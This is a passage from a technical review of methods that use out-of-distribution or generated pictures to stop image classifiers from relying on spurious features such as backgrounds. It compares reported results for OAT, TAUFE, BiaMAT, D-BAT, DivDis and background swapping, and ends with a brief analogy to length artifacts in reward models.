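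Limited capacity is another reason for the difference. Wei and colleagues warn that fitting the labels of a large outside dataset can take up so much of a network's capacity that training hardly converges. A network with little spare capacity benefits more from using the same sand feature for both datasets. The uniform label may therefore remove backgrounds less effectively as network capacity grows, although no experiment described here tests this directly.

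### Evidence from detection tests

If a method teaches the network to recognise outside pictures, the network should become better at detecting them. Park and colleagues tested this for TAUFE, training with LSUN scenes as the outside data and testing detection on house numbers. They used two detectors, one based on the uncertainty of the prediction and the other on an energy score computed from the class scores. The table shows the percentage of house numbers that each detector wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of the ordinary test pictures.

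| Target data | Detector | Ordinary training | TAUFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uncertainty | 20.67 | 22.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 20.06 | 22.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uncertainty | 45.76 | 47.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 35.35 | 37.82 |

With TAUFE, detection of out-of-distribution images became slightly worse in all four comparisons, and other measures changed little. Park and colleagues conclude that TAUFE has no significant effect on detection. This is evidence that the network did not learn to recognise out-of-distribution images in general. Outlier exposure does teach networks something like this, and it greatly improved detection in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments.

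However, the network may have learned to recognise LSUN pictures in particular. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) explains large gains from outlier exposure by the close resemblance between the outside pictures used in training and those in the test. House numbers look very different from living rooms, so a network could recognise one and miss the other. A test on new LSUN pictures would show whether the network learned to recognise LSUN pictures in particular.

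The result also suggests that training TAUFE on living rooms did little to suppress the features of house numbers. If those features had shrunk close to zero, the network would have been undecided about the house-number images, and both detectors should have rejected more of them. The training may still have affected the features of CIFAR's cats and dogs, whose photographs are more like LSUN's, but Park and colleagues did not measure this.

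Regmi comes closer to a direct test because the outside pictures in the main experiments are designed to contain the right backgrounds. The method makes them from the training pictures in three steps.

1. Compute how strongly each pixel affects the score of the correct class, and keep only the pixels with the largest effect. These tend to lie on the bird.
2. Change those pixels in the direction that raises the score, but by so much that the bird is no longer recognisable.
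3. Train the network to give the result, which still has its original background, equal probabilities for all classes.

On Waterbirds, the network then accepted only 11.4% of landscapes without birds, compared with 60.4% after ordinary training. Accuracy on the birds hardly changed, at 93.59% compared with 93.72%. The network must have learned something more general than spotting the unnatural patches in the altered pictures, because the landscapes in the test had no such patches.

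The model could have learned to give the background less weight, or only to ignore the background when no bird is present. We can't tell which from the nearly constant average accuracy. Zohrabi and colleagues write that outlier exposure with synthetic pictures reduces reliance on spurious correlations. Better detection is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish it.

### Indecision about pictures that deserve an answer

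A foggy photograph of a camel still shows a camel, but it may resemble the out-of-distribution data more than the clear photographs in the training set. Training with the uniform label can then make the network assign similar probabilities to every class for a picture it used to classify correctly.

Under Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula, an ideal network's probability for "camel" rather than "cow" falls from 90% to 54% if the foggy picture has only a 10% chance of coming from the target data. The answer is still right, but the margin over "cow" shrinks from 80 percentage points to 8. A real network only approximates these probabilities, so a small error is enough to change the answer.

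The balance of the two losses can make this worse. Regmi points out that the gradient from a labelled picture shrinks as the network becomes confident, while the gradient from a confidently classified outside picture does not. If a two-class network gives a labelled camel a probability of 99%, the derivative of the loss with respect to the camel score is −0.01. For an outside picture with the same prediction, it is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, which is 49 times as large in magnitude. Regmi's method rescales the features to limit such overconfidence.

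Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, prove a general version of the conflict. Let U be the average uniform-label loss on outside pictures, which is at least log c for c classes. Then, for pictures of the task's own classes under changed conditions,

average loss ≥ C − √(2(U − log c)) − 2d.

C is a constant that depends on the kind of network and the data. The term d measures how much the disagreement between two networks can differ between the two kinds of picture. As training lowers U towards log c, the square root shrinks and the lower limit on the loss rises. If d is small, a network that is uncertain about outside pictures must also be uncertain about the changed pictures. If d is large, the theorem guarantees very little. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice because outside pictures are so diverse that some will resemble the task's classes.

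The theorem is about the cross-entropy loss, which can rise without more mistakes. A network that gives the label "camel" a 54% probability for a picture of a camel has a high loss but the right answer, so experiments are needed to find out whether accuracy falls too. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with six detection methods, one of which uses the uniform label on outside pictures. All six made more errors than the ordinary network on pictures under changed conditions, and some lost about 15% in accuracy under slight noise.

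*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examined outlier exposure on its own. The experiment trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with and without outside pictures from TIN-597, a selection of ImageNet classes. Three test sets contained CIFAR-10's classes under changed conditions:

- STL-10, without the one class that CIFAR-10 lacks
- CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes
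- CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and snow, to the CIFAR-10 test pictures

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these pictures by an average of more than 10% across three runs. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures also fell, but detection of unfamiliar classes improved on most datasets.

This result counts against the shared-features explanation. If outlier exposure mainly removed undesirable features, accuracy should have risen on pictures from other sources, where relying on those features causes the most errors. But none of the three test sets isolates the background, so the network may have relied less on backgrounds and still lost accuracy for other reasons.

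*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that changes to a picture range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. If the fog hides the camel completely, the network should give every class equal probability. But this is a poor defence of the lost accuracy here, because the ordinary network classified many of the same pictures correctly.

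### How far the harm carries over to OAT

OAT's standard version uses the same form of loss as this outlier exposure experiment, and Lee and colleagues also used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table compares the two designs.

| | Outlier exposure experiment | OAT |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pictures | TIN-597 | Five million from 80 Million Tiny Images |
| Labelled and outside pictures per step | 128 and 256 | 64 and 64 |
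| Weight of the outside loss | 0.5 | 1 |
| Passes through the labelled pictures | 100 | About 100 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Fell | Rose from 94.46% to 95.20% |

OAT gave the loss on outside data twice as much weight, but accuracy on ordinary pictures still rose, so a strong outside loss doesn't explain the harm by itself. The uniform label doesn't always lower accuracy in outlier exposure either. Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they used OpenImages as the outside data.

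The choice of outside pictures may be the more important difference, since OAT's screening should have removed most of those resembling cats or trucks.

The sources of the pictures differ too. CIFAR-10 is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so a network trained with OAT can't easily separate the two datasets by their overall appearance. TIN-597 comes from ImageNet, as do STL-10 and many of the pictures in CINIC-10. The network in the outlier exposure experiment could have learned to make uncertain predictions for anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph, including a cat or a truck. This is a conjecture, and it can't explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose pictures come from CIFAR-10.

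Lee and colleagues tested OAT on ordinary and adversarially attacked pictures, but not on pictures from other sources or with common corruptions. OAT raised accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it could still lower accuracy on unusual ones. TAUFE's effect on unusual pictures is even less certain, because it changes the features rather than the probabilities. Testing both methods on CIFAR-10-C would require no new training data.

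## What can be done when the datasets share only some features?

Out-of-distribution images often share both desirable and undesirable features with the labelled images. Developers can then sort the out-of-distribution images, limit their influence, use them to train models that disagree, or create more suitable images themselves. Each method replaces the shared-features assumption with a different one.

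### Sorting the outside pictures

Lee and Lee compared true and uniform labels and found that neither was best for every outside dataset. With their method, BiaMAT (biased multi-domain adversarial training), they therefore choose the label for each picture separately. They assume that all outside pictures share non-robust features with the target data, but only some share robust ones. Pictures that share robust features keep their true labels, and the rest get the uniform label.

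The network's own confidence decides which pictures get which label:

1. Train the network adversarially on the target data alone for a few epochs.
2. Average the network's highest class probability over a batch of target pictures, and multiply the result by a constant π to get a threshold.
3. In each later step, draw 128 target pictures and 128 outside pictures.
4. If the highest target-class probability for an outside picture is below the threshold, give it the uniform label. Otherwise keep its true label, which the network predicts with a second final layer.
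5. Attack all the pictures, then lower the target loss plus α times the outside loss, with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose the average in step 2 is 0.6. With π = 0.55, a value that Lee and Lee used, the threshold is 0.33. A picture of a wolf that the network classifies as a dog with 50% probability keeps the label "wolf", while a house number with a top probability of 20% gets the uniform label. Training on the uniform label then lowers the network's confidence on similar pictures, which makes them easier to separate from the useful ones. It can also reinforce a mistake, because if a useful picture starts below the threshold, training lowers the network's confidence on it further.

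The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. In the last row, the outside data are the other 900 ImageNet classes.

| Target data and training | No outside data | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 48.53 | 48.61 | 50.08 | 49.48 | 50.78 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.93 | 53.94 | 55.48 | 55.24 | 56.64 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 24.13 | – | – | 26.49 | 27.65 |
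| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.82 | – | – | 29.24 | 31.87 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, PGD | 29.54 | – | – | 30.64 | 32.88 |

No outside dataset lowered robustness, though the house-number images barely raised it. ImageNet helped most. BiaMAT kept the true labels for a relatively large share of ImageNet pictures and gave most pictures from the other three datasets the uniform label. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, BiaMAT beat the better of the two fixed labels by only 0.1 to 0.5 points. Its main advantage is that developers don't have to work out which label suits each dataset.

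BiaMAT also avoids forcing every outside picture into one of the target classes, which is a weakness of guessing labels. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, guessing labels for CIFAR-100 pictures lowered robust accuracy from 53.93% to 50.81%, but BiaMAT raised it to 55.48%. Combining two outside datasets did not reliably improve on using one.

However, confidence is a poor criterion for spurious features. If the network confidently calls an empty dune a camel, BiaMAT keeps the dune's true label, so nothing corrects the network's response to sand. Lee and Lee designed the method for adversarial robustness, and it suits that purpose better than the desert problem.

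### Limiting the amount

A simpler response is to use less OOD data. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, show that a small amount can lower the error on the target task while a larger amount from the same source raises it. Unlike the OOD examples in OAT, theirs keep their class labels. For instance, a rotated picture of a bird is still labeled as a bird.

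Their simplest model has two classes and one feature, and the classifier puts its threshold halfway between the two class averages. There are n target examples and m outside examples, and the outside examples are shifted by Δ. If the feature has standard deviation σ within each class, the average squared error of the threshold is

(mΔ / (n + m))² + σ² / (n + m).

The first term is the bias from the shifted examples, and the second is the chance error, which shrinks as the total number of examples grows. With n = 100, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6, the squared error is 1.00 without outside data. It falls to 0.90 with 24 outside examples, but it exceeds 1.00 with more than about 64 and reaches 1.14 with 100.

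De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. When the task was to tell birds from cats, adding more pictures rotated by a small angle kept lowering the error. With rotations of 60 or 135 degrees, 20 rotated pictures for every ordinary one gave a higher error than a smaller number did. ImageNet pictures of CIFAR-10's classes, however, helped on CIFAR-10 at every amount tested. The initial benefit shrank or disappeared when there were many target examples, because chance error was already small.

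The same trade-off probably exists for the uniform label, except that the harm is the loss of desirable features instead of bias. De Silva and colleagues did not test this, so their thresholds don't carry over to OAT or TAUFE.

### Weighting the outside data

Developers can also keep all the outside examples and give them less weight. De Silva and colleagues minimise

a · (average target loss) + (1 − a) · (average outside loss),

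where a lies between 0 and 1. OAT's objective has the same form, with a = 1/(1 + α), so its usual setting of α = 1 corresponds to a = 0.5.

They derive the best weight from an upper bound on the target error. Let ρ be, roughly, the flexibility of the model divided by the distance between the two datasets. If n ≥ 4ρ², the best weight is a = 1, which ignores the outside data. Otherwise it is

a = n/(n + m) · (1 + √(m² / (4ρ²(n + m) − nm))).

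With 100 examples of each kind and 4ρ² = 400, the formula gives a ≈ 0.69. As the datasets differ more, ρ shrinks and a moves closer to 1. The formula is mainly a guide, because ρ is hard to estimate and the bound is far above the true error.

In practice, De Silva and colleagues searched for the best weight by trial. The best weight was very close to 1 in their experiments but never exactly 1, so even very different outside data helped somewhat. For OAT, this would mean an α far below 1.

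De Silva and colleagues name two requirements that limit the method's practical use: developers must know which examples are out-of-distribution, and they need separate target data to tune the weight. OAT and TAUFE meet the first requirement because developers add the outside data themselves. The second is harder to meet when the aim is to remove a background. If the tuning pictures also show camels in deserts, the search will favour a weight that leaves the network relying on sand.

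### Training models to disagree

OAT and TAUFE try to make one model ignore the undesirable features. Another approach trains two or more models that rely on different features and chooses between them afterwards. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training pictures that all show either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A model that recognises the animal and a model that recognises the background would both label these pictures perfectly, but one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to tell which model is right.

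Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after the other, in a method called D-BAT. The first model is an ordinary classifier. The second minimises

average over target data of L(x, y) + α · average over outside data of −log(p_1(1 − p_2) + (1 − p_1)p_2),

where p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities that the two models assign to "camel". Suppose the first model gives an outside picture a probability of 95%. The penalty is about 2.35 if the second model gives the same probability, 0.69 if it gives 50%, and 0.10 if it gives 5%. The uniform label rewards indecision, whereas this loss rewards the opposite answer.

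Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee that the models use different features. On the outside pictures, a model could use the same feature as the first and simply reverse the answer. The method of Lee, Yao and Finn, DivDis, therefore makes the predictions statistically independent. It trains several final layers, or heads, on the same features and minimises the mutual information between each pair,

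Σ p(j, k) log( p(j, k) / (p(j) p(k)) ).

Here p(j, k) is the probability, over the outside pictures, that the first head predicts class j and the second predicts class k. p(j) and p(k) are the probabilities of each prediction taken separately. The sum is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. An optional extra term stops a head from putting all the outside pictures in one class.

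To choose a head, developers label the few outside pictures on which the heads disagree most and keep the most accurate head. They can also look at which part of a picture each head responds to.

### Why the features must come apart

Suppose the outside data contain equal numbers of camels on sand, camels on grass, cows on sand and cows on grass. A head that classifies animals and a head that classifies backgrounds agree on half of the pictures, and their mutual information is zero. If the data contain only camels on sand and cows on grass, the two heads always agree, and their mutual information is at its maximum of log 2. The only way to lower it is to make one head worse at recognising both the animal and the background.

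Disagreement methods thus allow the outside data to contain desirable features, as long as these don't always occur with the undesirable ones. Images of a llama on grass and a goat in the desert would weaken the shape feature under OAT but are ideal for D-BAT. A first model that relies on the background calls the llama a cow and the goat a camel, so the second model has to give the opposite answers, which it can do by using shape.

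Empty landscapes suit OAT but are less suitable for D-BAT. The first model classifies an empty dune as a camel, so the second has to classify it as a cow, even though the picture contains no animal. It can do this by using sand as evidence against camels. In DivDis, a second head could also meet the objective by giving cow and camel equal probability for every landscape.

In many of these experiments, the unlabelled pictures show the task's own classes, so they aren't OOD data in the sense used for OAT. But Pagliardini and colleagues also tested pictures of other classes. In one task, each picture joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a coat or a dress. In training, each digit always appeared with the same garment, and in the test, the garment determined the correct label. Ordinary training reached 52.9% accuracy, close to guessing. D-BAT reached 89.0% when the unlabelled pictures joined the digits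 to other kinds of clothing, and 94.8% when they came from the test distribution.

With cars and trucks instead of clothes, the other classes helped much less. Accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 58.0%, compared with 73.3% when the outside pictures showed cars and trucks. Frogs and cats may share too few desirable features with vehicles for the second model to discover the right ones.

Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds without any training pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks. DivDis also used unlabelled pictures with all four combinations of bird and background, and 16 labels for choosing the head. It did less well at classifying hair colour in portraits, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an older method.

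Like OAT and TAUFE, these methods fail if the network can tell the datasets apart too easily. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT doesn't produce diverse features when the second model can recognise the outside pictures more easily than it can learn another way to classify the labelled ones. That model can then keep using sand to classify the labelled pictures and reverse its answers only on the outside ones.

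### How much the choice of pictures matters

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use a spurious ratio to measure how often the features agree. This is the share of unlabelled pictures on which a classifier using only the spurious feature gives the right answer. At a ratio of 1, the background always matches the animal. At 0.5 it is uninformative, and at 0 it is always misleading.

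In a two-feature example, D-BAT finds the correct classifier at a ratio of 0. A sequential version of DivDis finds it at 0.5 but learns a mixture of the two features at 0. Experiments on pictures that joined digits to cars or trucks gave similar results. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the ratio moved away from each method's best value, and it approached that of random guessing as the ratio neared 1. Training more models or changing the weight of the disagreement term did not make up for unsuitable data.

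The right unlabelled data also depend on the network. Benoit and colleagues kept the training pictures fixed and compared D-BAT on two unlabelled sets. With the first set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. With the second, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. The two networks tended to rely on different spurious features, and each needed unlabelled pictures in which that feature was misleading. Developers who don't know which feature their network tends to rely on can't be sure that a dataset is suitable.

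### Generated pictures and hard training pictures

Collecting pictures with unusual combinations of features is often difficult, so Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generate them in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. They train a diffusion model, which produces pictures by gradually removing noise, on data in which the features always occur together. Early in training, the model produces many new combinations, but the pictures don't look much like the data. As training continues, the pictures start to look right but mostly repeat the old combinations, so developers need to stop training somewhere in between.

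Scimeca and colleagues then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on the generated pictures, using five measures of disagreement. When the networks weren't trained to disagree, they all relied on the easiest feature. The table shows the share that relied mainly on another feature after training with the measure that worked best in each case.

| Data | Easiest feature | Generated pictures | Real pictures with new combinations |
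|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Colour | 11% | 16% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Pale skin | 9% | 14% |

Generated pictures removed dependence on the easiest feature in only a minority of the networks, although Scimeca and colleagues say they are sufficient for this. Real pictures worked better throughout. Accuracy on the original task also fell, for example from 92.0% to 81.6% in the UTKFace test with the largest shift. Generated pictures would still be useful if developers could identify the few networks in which they worked.

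In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) train models to disagree on the training pictures themselves, so they need no extra pictures. The models disagree most strongly on the pictures that are hardest for the ensemble. Ensembles of five models trained on ImageNet reached 43.0% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, compared with 37.9% for a single model. DivDis reached 36.3% and a parallel version of D-BAT 37.8%, although both used separate pictures for the models to disagree on.

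Rubinstein and colleagues report that the choice of these separate pictures made little difference, which seems to contradict Benoit and colleagues. One possible reason is that ImageNet has no single spurious feature that predicts all its labels. Another is that Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last two layers of each model, which limits how different the models can become.

### Building the pictures

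When developers know that the background is the problem, they can create the missing combinations of foreground and background themselves. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, swaps backgrounds in three steps.

1. Divide a few hundred training pictures into a grid of patches, mark each patch as foreground or background, and train a network to make the same distinction. For Waterbirds, 287 pictures and a grid of 16 × 16 patches were enough.
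2. Use this network to cut the animal out of every training picture, and fill the hole with a second network that completes images.
3. Resize, shift and rotate each animal, then paste it onto a random background. To choose the background, pick a class at random and then one of that class's pictures.

The third step breaks the correlation between bird and background without any background labels. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so choosing the class at random gives each bird both kinds of background about equally often.

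On Waterbirds without counterexamples, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.4% with ordinary training to 92.2%. The quality of the filled-in background mattered little, since filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Marking too few patches as foreground was much worse than marking too many, probably because it left parts of the bird in the background.

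Roder and Schweighofer also made a dataset of four types of vehicle in four settings, such as cities and rural areas. Accuracy on the worst group was 9.5% with ordinary training and 87.2% with background swapping. Swapping reached 90.1% when it used exact outlines of the vehicles instead of learned ones, so better separation of vehicles from backgrounds would still help. The method doesn't check whether an object fits its new background.

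Its closest competitor, an earlier method by Chang and colleagues, is more similar to OAT. It adds two kinds of altered picture: some keep the object and replace its surroundings, and others remove the object and fill the gap with background. Training lowers the probability of the original class on pictures without the object. In Roder and Schweighofer's test on Waterbirds without counterexamples, this method reached 79.1% accuracy on the worst group.

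This is better evidence about backgrounds than the average accuracies reported for OAT and TAUFE, because it shows that the model relied much less on a known background after training that included empty landscapes. However, the pictures with replaced surroundings may have produced most of the gain. The method also used an exact outline of the bird in every training picture. Developers who have such outlines don't need to assume that another dataset shares the right features.

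### Methods that need no outside data

Some recent methods instead search for counterexamples among the pictures developers already have. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORD, a method that keeps a trained network's features fixed and looks for pictures whose features are closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own. For example, the features of a waterbird on land might be closer to the landbird average.

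Such a picture could also be unusual for harmless reasons, so CHORD repeats the search with the features of several other pretrained networks. For each resulting split, it rescales the original network's features to reduce the difference between usual and unusual pictures. If this brings an unusual picture closest to its own class, CHORD treats it as a likely counterexample. It then retrains the final layer, sampling these pictures more often.

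Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.60% to 93.11% on Waterbirds and from 47.20% to 89.06% for hair colour in CelebA. Both results slightly exceed the figures Li and colleagues give for group DRO, which needs group labels. Replacing the splits from the other networks with random ones lowered the CelebA accuracy to 75.28%, so the content of those splits matters.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select a smaller training set. They first train a network that concentrates on the pictures it learns most easily, which are usually those with the spurious feature. They then train a second network to learn what the first one missed. From the two networks' losses, they separately score how difficult each picture's spurious and desirable features are, and they use these scores to choose which pictures to keep. Ordinary training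 on a selected 10% of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

Both methods need the data to contain some counterexamples, and CHORD also needs the fixed features to contain enough information about the animal. If every camel in the data stands on sand, learning that sand is irrelevant requires new pictures or knowledge about the background, because giving some of the existing pictures more weight can't reveal it. When counterexamples exist, the results on Waterbirds suggest trying these methods before searching for a suitable outside dataset.

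### A counterpart in reward models

A similar problem arises with reward models, which score answers to a prompt so that developers can use the scores to train a language model. *RRM* (2024) argues that the usual way of training reward models fails to separate signals that depend on the prompt from artifacts that don't. Length would be such an artifact if longer answers won most of the comparisons in the training data. The paper derives a form of data augmentation from a causal analysis and reports that it improved both the reward model's accuracy and the language models trained with that reward model.

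Answers written for other prompts are natural outside data here because they have a length and a style but don't address the prompt. If developers marked two such answers of different lengths as a tie, the reward model would learn that length alone doesn't make an answer better, much as a classifier learns from the uniform label that sand alone doesn't indicate a camel.

The second half of the shared-features assumption, that the datasets don't share desirable features, would still be a concern. An answer to the wrong prompt can also be clear and factually correct, so labeling a clear answer and a muddled one as a tie would teach the reward model to ignore clarity as well. Pairing answers with similar desirable qualities would reduce this risk. *RRM* proposes a related step for future work, filtering the added pairs and matching their artifacts.
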